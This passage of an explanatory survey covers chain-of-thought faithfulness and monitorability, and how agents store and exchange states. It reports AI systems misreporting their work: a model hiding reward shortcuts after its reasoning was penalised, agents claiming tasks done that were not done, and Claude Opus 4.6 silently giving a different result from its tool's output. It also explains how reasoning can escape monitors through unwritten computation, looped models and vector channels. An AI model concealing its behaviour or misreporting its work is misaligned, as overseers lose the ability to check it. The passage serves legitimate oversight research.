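These percentages apply only to questions where the hint worked. *Lie to Me* (2026) measured how often that happens in 12 reasoning models. Averaged over six kinds of hint, the share of answers that switched to the hinted option ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. Hints that involved unethical access to the answer or appealed to the user's opinion changed answers most often. A careful test also has to allow for answers that would have changed without the hint, since a model that samples its words can give different answers to the same question.

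*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the usual conclusion and argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. The argument relies on separating two effects. Let $A(x, z)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given prompt $x$ and reasoning $z$, and let $x'$ and $z'$ be the prompt with the hint and the reasoning the model writes in response to it. In the usual definitions,

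$$\text{direct} = A(x', z) - A(x, z), \qquad \text{indirect} = A(x, z') - A(x, z)$$

The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when the hint is added but the reasoning stays the same, and the indirect effect is the change when the hint is left out but the reasoning is replaced with the reasoning it produced. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.1 at first, 0.2 with only the hint added, and 0.7 with only the reasoning replaced. The direct effect is then 0.1 and the indirect effect 0.6, so most of the hint's influence goes through the written reasoning, even if that reasoning never mentions the hint.

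In one example from the paper, the model reinterpreted "electrical path" as a physical path that has to stay unobstructed, which led to the hinted answer. In another, the model's reasoning skipped options that it needed to cover. Someone checking such reasoning step by step could catch the bad step, but wouldn't learn why the model took it. A model that fails the hint test has therefore given incomplete reasoning, but it may still have used that reasoning to reach its answer.

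### Cutting and editing the text

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tests whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes, paraphrasing it or replacing it with filler. If the answer stays the same under all these changes, the written steps probably didn't determine it. The results varied widely by task. On three of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time, while on algebra problems it did so more than 60% of the time. On most tasks, larger and more capable models depended less on their written reasoning. The news forecaster described earlier is a recent example of an answer that depends little on the written reasoning, since its forecasts were mostly settled before it began to reason.

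A model that doesn't need its written reasoning may still describe its computation correctly, much as a person can explain a sum they have already done in their head. A model can also need its written reasoning and still describe its computation incorrectly, as in the failing-test example.

Results on BonaFide are direct evidence that the two kinds of test measure different things. BonaFide is a collection of 1,016 chains of thought whose final answers follow a misleading hint, and a chain is labeled faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint. The truncation test was barely better than guessing at identifying the unfaithful chains.

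### How much the reasoning reveals about the output

People who oversee agents often have a more practical aim, which is to catch misbehaviour. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines how much written reasoning helps with this. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the chain of thought, $O$ the output, and $Y$ the property that a monitor is looking for, such as whether code cheats on a test. An ideal monitor works out which outputs the reasoning is likely to lead to and judges each of them:

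$$\Pr(Y \mid X, Z) = \sum_O g(Y \mid X, O)\;\pi(O \mid X, Z)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of each output, and $g$ is the probability that an output has the property. The uplift, $\delta = \alpha_{\text{CoT}} - \alpha_{\text{Prompt}}$, is the monitor's score with the reasoning minus its score with the prompt alone.

Reading an agent's reasoning can improve a monitor's accuracy, a gain called uplift, only if the conditional mutual information $I(Z; O \mid X)$ is above zero. This is the number of bits by which the reasoning $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the output $O$ for someone who already has the prompt $X$. Suppose an agent given the same prompt cheats on half its runs. If its reasoning always reveals whether it is cheating, a reader gains one bit, and a monitor's accuracy can rise from 50% to 100%. The uplift is zero if the agent writes the same words every time.

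Positive information isn't enough, because a real monitor only approximates the ideal one. It may fail to understand text that determines the output, for example because the text is heavily compressed.

The measure also assesses how well the reasoning predicts the output, not whether it reveals the output's cause. A long argument for answer D predicts answer D very well, but may give no sign that a hint led the model to it. A model could therefore score highly on this measure and fail every hint test. The measure is suitable for monitoring whether an agent is about to delete a database, but not for investigating why it tried to.

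### Comparing the path of the states with the path of the text

All of these tests use only the network's inputs and outputs. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, from October 2026, uses a method called VERITAS to compare the text with activations. The method is based on the idea that when reasoning is faithful, the activations and the text should change together as it proceeds.

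The experimenters feed a question and a finished chain of thought to a model and record its activations at the ends of sentences and clauses. They divide the text into five stages and average the activations within each, which gives one vector for every layer and stage. To find out what distinguishes faithful reasoning, they take pairs of chains that answer the same question, one faithful (A) and one unfaithful (B), and average the differences:

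$$\Delta_{\ell,p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q}\left(\bar{h}^{A}_{q,\ell,p} - \bar{h}^{B}_{q,\ell,p}\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the layer, $p$ the stage, and $q$ runs over the $n$ questions. Comparing answers to the same question removes most of the influence of its topic. The J-lens then supplies words for each difference, namely the tokens whose directions lie closest to it. A simple classifier uses these words to judge new chains of thought. It takes into account where in the grid the words appear, which ones appear, and how their strength changes between neighbouring layers and stages.

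The words suggest how the two kinds of reasoning differ. In faithful reasoning, words about the task, such as "question" and "context", stayed prominent, and words about checking grew stronger in later stages and deeper layers. In unfaithful reasoning, the task words faded early, and words about explaining and concluding replaced them.

The experimenters also converted the visible text into the same space by counting its words at each stage. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the visible and internal paths followed more similar trends in faithful reasoning, especially near the end. We would expect this if the expression map preserves structure, but word counts are a crude stand-in for text, since "A is right and B is wrong" and "B is right and A is wrong" have the same counts.

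VERITAS was, on average, a better detector than every competing method. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faithful chains and the accuracy on unfaithful chains, so guessing scores 50%. The activations came from two models, Qwen and Llama.

| Method | BonaFide, Qwen | BonaFide, Llama | Five datasets, Qwen | Five datasets, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that reads only the text | 58.1% | 42.5% | 57.5% | 50.2% |
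| Truncation test | 53.7% | 52.2% | 60.7% | 56.4% |
| Plain probe on the last token | 81.9% | 74.0% | 63.7% | 64.4% |
| VERITAS | 85.2% | 88.4% | 74.9% | 73.7% |

The activations, however, mostly don't come from the model that wrote the reasoning. Ten models wrote the chains in BonaFide and four wrote those in the other datasets, and the experimenters replayed all of them through Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. A replay model receives only the question and the text, so the ceiling that Denamganaï proved applies, and its activations can't reveal anything about the original model's computation beyond what is in the text. The results therefore show that unfaithful reasoning leaves traces in its wording and that the small language models used as judges miss many of them, but not that the original model's internal process differed from what it wrote.

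The labels have a similar weakness. BonaFide labels a text "faithful" if it acknowledges the hint, and a detector could learn to recognise that acknowledgement without detecting anything about how the model reached its answer. Experts labelled the reasoning in the other four datasets, although Jacovi and Goldberg had argued that people can't grade faithfulness by reading. The detector also kept only 88 to 90% of its balanced accuracy when moved unchanged from one dataset to another. A score of 70% would therefore fall to about 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

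### Personas in the text and in the activations

Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, avoided the replay problem by recording four open models while they wrote their own reasoning. They compared the role each model seemed to play in its text with the role its activations suggested. The eight roles, or personas, are based on a theory of how people solve mathematics problems. For example, the interpreter restates the problem, the explorer tries out ideas, the verifier checks results and the arbiter commits to an answer.

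The experimenters made a vector for each persona by contrasting the model's activations when it was told to behave that way with its activations when it was told not to. They used projections onto these vectors to track how active each persona was. They call the eight measurements over time a polylogue, and say the word doesn't imply separate voices inside the model.

The text and the activations followed the same broad pattern, with the interpreter dominating the beginning and the arbiter the end. To compare individual paragraphs, the experimenters had another language model label each paragraph with one persona, and they ranked all eight personas by their activity in that paragraph. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the labelled persona, so it is 1 if that persona always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Random rankings give 0.34. A tougher comparison ignores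 the activations and gives every paragraph the same ranking, from the most common label to the least common.

| Model | Ranked by label frequency | Ranked by activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.51 | 0.47 |

The activations did better than the label frequencies in only two of the four models, and not by much. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the only model not specially trained in reasoning, the match was practically at chance. Its text almost never explored alternatives, although the explorer direction stayed active throughout.

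That could mean the model explores without writing it down, but more mundane explanations are also possible. The eight vectors overlap so much that they amount to only two to four independent directions, and the solver and verifier vectors are nearly parallel. A paragraph can also explore, calculate and check at once, but its label allows only one persona. Herrmann and colleagues consider the agreement only partly supported.

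Other results add to the doubt about what the vectors measure. Projections onto random directions were about as good as projections onto the persona vectors at predicting whether the final answer would be correct. Herrmann and colleagues also strengthened or weakened personas in particular paragraphs, based on which personas had been associated with correct answers. Accuracy rose by 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points in three models but fell from 53.0% to 38.5% in Phi-4-reasoning, the model in which text and activations had agreed most closely.

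### What training does to the text

If a developer penalises what a model writes in its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by no longer mentioning what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also covered the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts here are ways of getting credit for a task without doing it as intended. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

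Training had partly changed how the model put its behaviour into words, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have wrongly thought that training had removed most of the shortcuts. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Rewards may work better than penalties. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. It needs neither labels nor a monitor that the model could learn to evade. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor after other training. That training had compressed one model's reasoning, taught another to fool a monitor, and used synthetic documents for the third. Monitorability improved in all three. In models that had not been altered in these ways, the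 reasoning also became more relevant to the final answer. But because the reward is for predicting the output, it gives no direct incentive to mention a hint when the rest of the reasoning already makes the answer obvious.

Training that isn't aimed at the written reasoning can affect it too. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) tracks two properties through the stages of development: how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and controllability, or how well it can shape its written reasoning on request, for example by leaving something out.

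Language models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning as their perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how well a base model predicts text, and a value of 8 means the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Pretraining is mainly meant to lower perplexity, so progress in pretraining tends to bring more unwritten reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for this link and calls on every leading laboratory to publish its own figures. Models with low perplexity also tend to be larger and newer, so it is hard to tell from such comparisons exactly what causes the improvement.

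A model's control over its chain of thought can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by other models. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated low controllability as reassuring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning can't easily hide anything in it. The November results make low controllability less of a safeguard for future models.

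Both properties are imperfect proxies, as OpenAI acknowledges. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its real steps when it has room to, and one that can leave things out on request may never do so unprompted. But the evidence from these proxies is consistent with tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines leading models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other methods can't yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

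### Models that reason in vectors

Some models do part of their reasoning in vectors by design. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained a family of such models called Ouro. A looped model runs its whole stack of layers several times before it produces a token:

$$F^{(t)} = \mathrm{unembed} \circ \underbrace{M \circ M \circ \cdots \circ M}_{t\ \text{times}} \circ \mathrm{embed}$$

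where $M$ is the stack of layers and $t$ the number of loops. With one loop this is an ordinary transformer. The main Ouro models use up to four.

A small component called an exit gate decides how many loops a token needs. After each loop $j$ it gives a probability $\lambda_j$ of stopping there, and the model stops once the accumulated probability reaches a chosen threshold:

$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{n}(1 - \lambda_j) \geq q$$

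If the gate gives 0.2 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second, the accumulated probability rises from 0.2 to 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the model stops after two loops. Training encourages the gate to stop early when another loop would hardly improve the prediction.

Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. In controlled experiments, looping didn't let a model store more facts, but it made the model much better at combining them. Other models often combine facts in writing, for example when answering a question that depends on an intermediate fact it doesn't state.

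Zhu and colleagues also report that the looped models' reasoning traces agree better with their final outputs than ordinary chains of thought do, and take this as a sign of greater faithfulness. These traces are successive hidden states, each feeding into the next, so they are part of the computation in a way that a written explanation may not be. Readers still need a way to interpret them. Because training applies the unembedding after every loop, researchers can turn each state into a prediction of the next token, as with a logit lens, but one the model has been trained to work with. This would show them which token the model favoured after each loop, but it wouldn't explain why the model favoured it.

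Coconut, an earlier method that Zhu and colleagues describe, feeds the last layer's vector back into the model as the next input, in place of a token. The model can produce several of these "continuous thoughts" before it writes anything, so the last layer's output can affect later steps without passing through words. The text the model eventually writes is a readout of reasoning that has already taken place. It has the same standing as a self-report, and editing it can't show whether the earlier vectors mattered.

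### What a model has to write down

A common reply to these worries is that reasoning too long for a single run through the layers has to appear in the text. For ordinary transformers, this follows from the architecture. Attention in each layer uses only what lower layers have computed, so information can pass through each layer at most once before the model writes a token. Suppose a calculation has 100 steps that each depend on the one before and take up a whole layer. A model with 32 layers can do at most 32 steps per run, so it needs at least four runs, with at least three tokens between them to carry the intermediate results.

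The argument is sound, and it gives a reason to expect that long plans and calculations will leave some trace in the text. But that trace may not be easy to read. In the example, three tokens are enough in principle, while a reader might want a line for each of the 100 steps. The tokens also don't have to mean what they normally mean, as long as the model can use them later. So far, training on human text has kept most written reasoning close to ordinary language, but the architecture doesn't require it.

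The limit also applies to the number of consecutive steps, not their importance. Claude Opus 4.5 worked through a sum with three operations in a single run. Following a hint also takes few steps, and noticing that a grader checks only one number or recognising a test may too. When models gave a one-letter answer without writing any reasoning, a probe could often detect from the activation before the answer whether a hint had caused it. The influences that overseers most want to know about may therefore be among the easiest to leave out of the written reasoning.

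Looping raises the limit. With four loops, the 32-layer model can do up to 128 consecutive steps before it writes a token, so the whole 100-step calculation could happen without being written down. Models that feed vectors back in place of tokens have no fixed limit. The issue no longer concerns only small research models, since draganover cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called the chance to monitor written reasoning potentially fragile and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Architecture is one of those decisions, because it determines how much reasoning a model has to put into words.

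## Agents that store and exchange their states as text

A model rereads its own reasoning while it works on an answer. Between runs, an agent on a long task also rereads its earlier text, often in shortened form. Each new run computes fresh activations from the text of the agent's plans, notes and messages, so it starts without anything they leave out.

### Writing down and reading back

Let $e$ be the expression map, and let $r$ be the step in which a model reads text and arrives at a new internal state. If a run receives only the previous note, $t_k$, and some new information, $x_{k+1}$, it leaves behind the note

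$$t_{k+1} = e(r(t_k, x_{k+1}))$$

Suppose a coding agent works on a program over several runs, and its test log contains the line "Test 14 fails, but only when the server's clock is set to UTC".

| Run | What it reads | The note it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The log | Test 14 fails on some servers |
| 2 | The note from run 1 | Test 14 fails now and then |
| 3 | The note from run 2 | Test 14 is unreliable and can be ignored |

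Each note is a fairly natural paraphrase of the text before it, but the last is wrong, because the failure is entirely predictable. An agent that relies on that note in a fourth run will leave the bug in place.

Small losses can add up quickly. If a record contains 20 details and each rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping each detail, about 12 are left after ten rewrites, since $20 \times 0.95^{10} \approx 12$. Real summaries don't drop details at random, and the loss stops if later runs copy the record word for word.

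An agent can also avoid the build-up by writing each note from the original record. Because every note is then one step from the record, about 19 of the 20 details survive, however many runs there have been. In the example, an agent that reopened the log in any run would see the condition about the clock.

Re-reading the text can't recover information that was never written down. If the first run's activations represented a suspected cause of the failure, but no text mentioned it, a later run would have to work it out again. Re-reading also doesn't help when the record was false from the start. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Cemri and colleagues in which agents often described a task as complete without having carried it out.

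Zhou and colleagues argue that losses of this kind are built into communication in words. Many internal states of a sender lead to the same message, so the receiver can't recover the sender's state $h_t$ and arrives at some other state, $\hat{h}_t$. They add up the squared distances over all rounds, averaged over the agents:

$$L = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_t - \hat{h}_t \rVert^2$$

This is an argument, not an experimental result. The distance between two states is a poor measure of harm, because distant states can lead to the same next word, as in the lazy dog experiment. A receiver with a different job also needs a different state from the sender's. The omission about the clock matters because it changes what a later run does, but most of the difference between two activations may not change anything a later run does.

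### Finding the right note

Long records don't fit into a prompt, so a harness has to select which parts the model reads. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, describe how this works in Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are language-model agents built by Park and colleagues. Each agent's observations and plans go into one long file, the memory stream. When the agent has to decide something, a retrieval function ranks the entries by a weighted sum of their importance, recency and relevance to the situation, and the model reads only the top-ranked entries.

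Suppose importance, recency and relevance are weighted equally, and an agent is planning a cake for a party. An old entry, "Maria is allergic to nuts", scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, a total of 1.2. "The bakery had walnuts today" scores 0.2, 1.0 and 0.8, a total of 2.0. If there is room for only one entry, the agent retrieves the one about the bakery and buys walnuts. If the prompt had mentioned that Maria was coming, the relevance of the allergy might have risen to 1.0, which would have tied the two entries. The allergy was stored all along, but retrieving it depended on the agent already having some reason to look for it.

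The agents also reflect, meaning the model generates questions about recent events, answers them, and stores the answers in the same file. An agent can therefore later retrieve a mistaken conclusion along with its actual observations.

### Beliefs written in English

The note about Test 14 seems to express something the agent believes. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make a stronger claim about agents like those in Smallville. They argue that the best candidate for an agent's belief is a sentence with the same content in its memory stream, and that the best candidate for a desire is a sentence there that begins "You desire that".

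In one example, an agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The harness put this goal and a summary of recent events into the planning prompt. The agent then went round the town, invited every resident and asked what activities they would like.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs and desires are internal representations. In his account, these representations can be true or false (or satisfied or not), have causal powers, and largely follow the generalisations of common-sense psychology. They argue that an agent's stored sentences fit this account because the sentences have meanings and affect what the agent does, and people can predict its behaviour by reading them. They conclude that these agents have a language of thought, which is English.

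If they are right, an overseer could find out what such an agent believes by reading the file, without translating any vectors. The expression map would still matter when the model wrote a sentence, but the written sentence would itself be the belief rather than a report of one.

One objection is that a sentence in a file does nothing until a model reads it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that the model does all the relevant information processing, and compare it to the agent's cerebral cortex. If two models read "Test 14 is unreliable", one might ignore the test while the other investigated it. Both agents would have the same sentence, so the difference between them would lie in the models' activations and weights.

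Adam Bradley (2025), in *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing*, objects that both the behaviour and the architecture of language agents raise doubts about whether they have beliefs and desires of the relevant sort. A thought experiment from the philosopher Ned Block shows why the inside of the model matters. Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up every reply in an enormous table. If such a table replaced the model in a Smallville agent, the agent's files and behaviour could stay the same, but few people would say it believed anything.

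Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can reply that human memories also do nothing until they are retrieved. In their account, the architecture makes a sentence a belief or a desire by determining how the agent uses it. But this doesn't ensure that the sentence has its ordinary meaning. As with the relabelled verbaliser, a harness could store the negation of every sentence and negate it again before the model reads it. The agent would behave as before, but the file would mislead anyone who read it.

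Another of their conditions creates a difficulty. They deny that a marionette has beliefs, because the explanation of its movements depends on the puppeteer's thoughts about those movements. They say the same of characters in a novel whose author works out what each would do. A model that reads "You desire to hold a party" and computes what such a person would do next seems similar to that author. They might answer that there is no puppeteer, since they doubt that a language model on its own has desires stable enough to make it an agent. Experiments are needed to determine whether the activations represent the character as someone separate, because the stored sentences don't show this.

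An experimenter can easily test whether a stored sentence has the role described in the theory by editing that sentence in the file, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the agent behaves as the new sentence implies.

### A tool result that lost to an unwritten number

A model can ignore text in its context in favor of a result it has computed without writing it down. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers noticed that the model sometimes ignored surprising results from tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe one case in which a user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

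The system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but it also instructed the model to report results accurately. Describing the outputs as hidden may have made it easier for the model to pass over the discrepancy, so the case doesn't show how often this would happen under an ordinary prompt.

The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and had gone back to that number when it answered. They also referred to deception and to knowing that something was incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer. Because the descriptions of earlier tokens contained no such language, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

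They checked the account with an attribution graph, which breaks activations down into sparse autoencoder features and uses gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular output. Features for "ends in 91" were active across the original problem, before the tool had returned anything. When the model produced its answer, it attended more strongly to this earlier result than to the tool's output, and the features for "ends in 91" outweighed those for "ends in 92".

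The graph is good evidence for the verbaliser's account of where the number came from, but it doesn't test the words about deception. Neither method explains why the model left the conflict out of its reply. The lack of earlier deceptive language is also weak evidence that there was no plan, since verbalisers often miss things, as they did with the hints in Denamganaï's test.

The correct sum is 491, but the tool returned 492, so 491 is a false report of the tool's output. If a harness passed only 491 on to the next run, the agent would have no sign that the tool was broken and would keep using it. The log would still contain 492, so a run that re-read it could find the conflict. But the original run also had 492 in its input and still reported 491, so including the log in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

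The case also counts against the idea that an agent's beliefs are simply its stored sentences. The text contained "492", but the agent acted on a number that nobody had written down. A harness can only place a sentence in the prompt, and how much weight the sentence gets depends on the activations. This weakens the possible defense that the harness had never given tool outputs the role of beliefs.

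### Sending vectors instead of words

Agents that work together could communicate without text. In latent communication, one agent passes another its activations or the stored results of its attention layers. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of these methods, estimates that they carry three to four orders of magnitude more information per step than text. However, that figure compares capacities, not how much information the receiver can use.

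Several experiments have nevertheless reported gains from sharing internal states instead of text. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* describes pausing one model halfway through its layers, combining its activation with another model's, and letting it continue. This method performed up to 27% better than exchanging text, with less than a quarter of the computation. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* introduces LatentMAS, in which agents pass on their internal working memory without extra training. The paper reports higher accuracy than with text on mathematics, science, common-sense and coding tasks.

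*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used more controls to test a method called Interlat. One model writes a plan, and the software records the model's last-layer activation vector just before each word. A second model receives these vectors through a small trained adapter, instead of the words. Each vector determines the probability of each word the sender might have written at that point, so the message can carry alternatives that the written plan leaves out.

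The receiver had to complete tasks in Alfworld, a simulated household environment, within 20 steps. Du and colleagues also tested the method on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The table gives success rates in per cent, with Qwen2.5-7B as the receiver in the household tasks.

| What the receiver had | Household, seen tasks | Household, unseen tasks | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors for the current task | 70.5 | 65.4 | 36.9 |
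| The plan as text | 64.3 | 62.4 | 34.4 |
| No message | 62.1 | 62.2 | 33.3 |
| Vectors from a different task | 61.4 | 61.9 | not reported |
| Random vectors with similar overall statistics | 65.7 | 64.9 | not reported |
| Fine-tuning on written plans, no message | 67.1 | 64.9 | 38.4 |

The vectors scored higher than the text in every column, but the text version was a weak baseline, since even random vectors did better than it in the household tasks. Against a model fine-tuned on written plans, Interlat's advantage shrank to 3.4 points on seen tasks and half a point on unseen ones. On MATH, the fine-tuned model scored higher overall, and Interlat was ahead only on the hardest problems, by 15.8% to 15.1%.

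Vectors from a different task worked no better than sending no message, which suggests that the content of the message mattered. But this result is partly a product of training, which rewarded the receiver for responding differently to matching and mismatched vectors. The receiver didn't distinguish them at all for roughly the first 2,200 training steps. On unseen tasks, the real vectors did only half a point better than random ones, so little of the benefit there can have come from the message's content.

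*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) warns more generally that a latent message may change a receiver's behaviour even if the receiver doesn't use the information specific to that message, so a better score doesn't show that anything was communicated. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* found that, in a system of four agents, the hidden states identified the task and each agent's role almost perfectly but left most of the available space unused. A receiver usually already knows both the task and the roles from its own prompt.

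### When the lost information matters

In *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents*, Wenzel (2026) tried to show that agents lose something important when they communicate in text. A probe distinguished concepts with 99.4% accuracy from a compressed set of sparse-autoencoder features, but with 80.4% accuracy from the text channel. When Wenzel converted states into text and back into activations, 88% of the original features disappeared and different ones replaced them.

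Losing these features didn't affect the outcome. On tasks that involved recognising concepts across languages, the latent channel matched the text channel but never exceeded it, and adding latent features to the text didn't help either. Wenzel concluded that the lost features mostly or entirely encoded surface form, such as wording, rather than the meaning the tasks required. Such a round trip could score as very damaging on the measure that Zhou and colleagues propose, even though it did no measurable harm to the task. Wenzel suggests that vectors might still have an advantage on tasks with more complex concepts.

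An experiment with a chess engine had the opposite result. *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) connected a language model to Lc0, a strong chess engine that doesn't use language. The model could query the engine about any position, including one that would arise after a move it was considering. The experiment compared two versions of this setup, with the same language model and training method. In both, the model received a text summary of the engine's top moves, their probabilities and the engine's evaluation of the position. In one, it also received 32 vectors computed from the engine's activations.

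| Task (14-billion-parameter model) | Text only | Text and vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a human player's move | 45% | 53% |
| Ranking puzzles by difficulty (rank correlation) | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Ranking puzzles by how interesting people find them (rank correlation) | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Commentary on a game (score from a language-model judge) | 0.40 | 0.75 |

A model trained without any engine scored 0.07 on how interesting the puzzles were, so the text summary barely helped with that task. The vectors' content also mattered. When the experimenters filled the 32 places with a plain encoding of the board, the score was 0.08, and shuffling the engine's vectors removed most of their benefit.

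Harini and colleagues call the gap a verbalisation debt and argue that it grows with interaction, because each exchange loses some detail. The gap in reward widened throughout training, reaching a factor of two to three, and was largest on commentary and on judging how interesting a puzzle was. For commentary, the most common strategy the model with vectors learned was to play a hypothetical move, query the engine again and compare the positions. The text-only model mostly followed the engine's first choice, whatever the task.

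This is consistent with a loss that accumulates, but doesn't measure it directly. A gap that widens over training shows that one model is learning more from its input than the other. Commentary also differs from move prediction in many ways besides the number of exchanges. A more direct test would keep the task fixed and vary how many times the model consults the engine.

What the text contained helps reconcile the two experiments. Wenzel's sender was a language model, which has learned to put its representations into words, and the tasks depended on concepts that words convey well. The chess engine has never learned to write, so a program summarised its output, leaving out most of the engine's probabilities and evaluations. A person's interest in a puzzle may depend on those values. A longer summary might have reduced the difference, so the result is stronger evidence about this summary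 than about language in general. Harini and colleagues themselves describe text as lossless between two language models, which is an overstatement for activations but consistent with Wenzel's results.

Interlat falls between the two. Its sender was a language model whose vectors contained information about words it hadn't chosen, but its receiver had also been specially trained to use vectors. Some of its advantage over text may therefore come from that training rather than from information missing from the written plan.

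People can read text, an advantage that these scores don't measure. According to *Beyond tokens*, developers have mostly settled on text where people need to oversee the result and vectors for intermediate signals between agents. This division could hide the steps where problems begin. Researchers could catch the misreported 491 because the tool had returned its 492 as text mid-task. If that result had passed between agents as a vector, the researchers would have needed a verbaliser just to detect the conflict.
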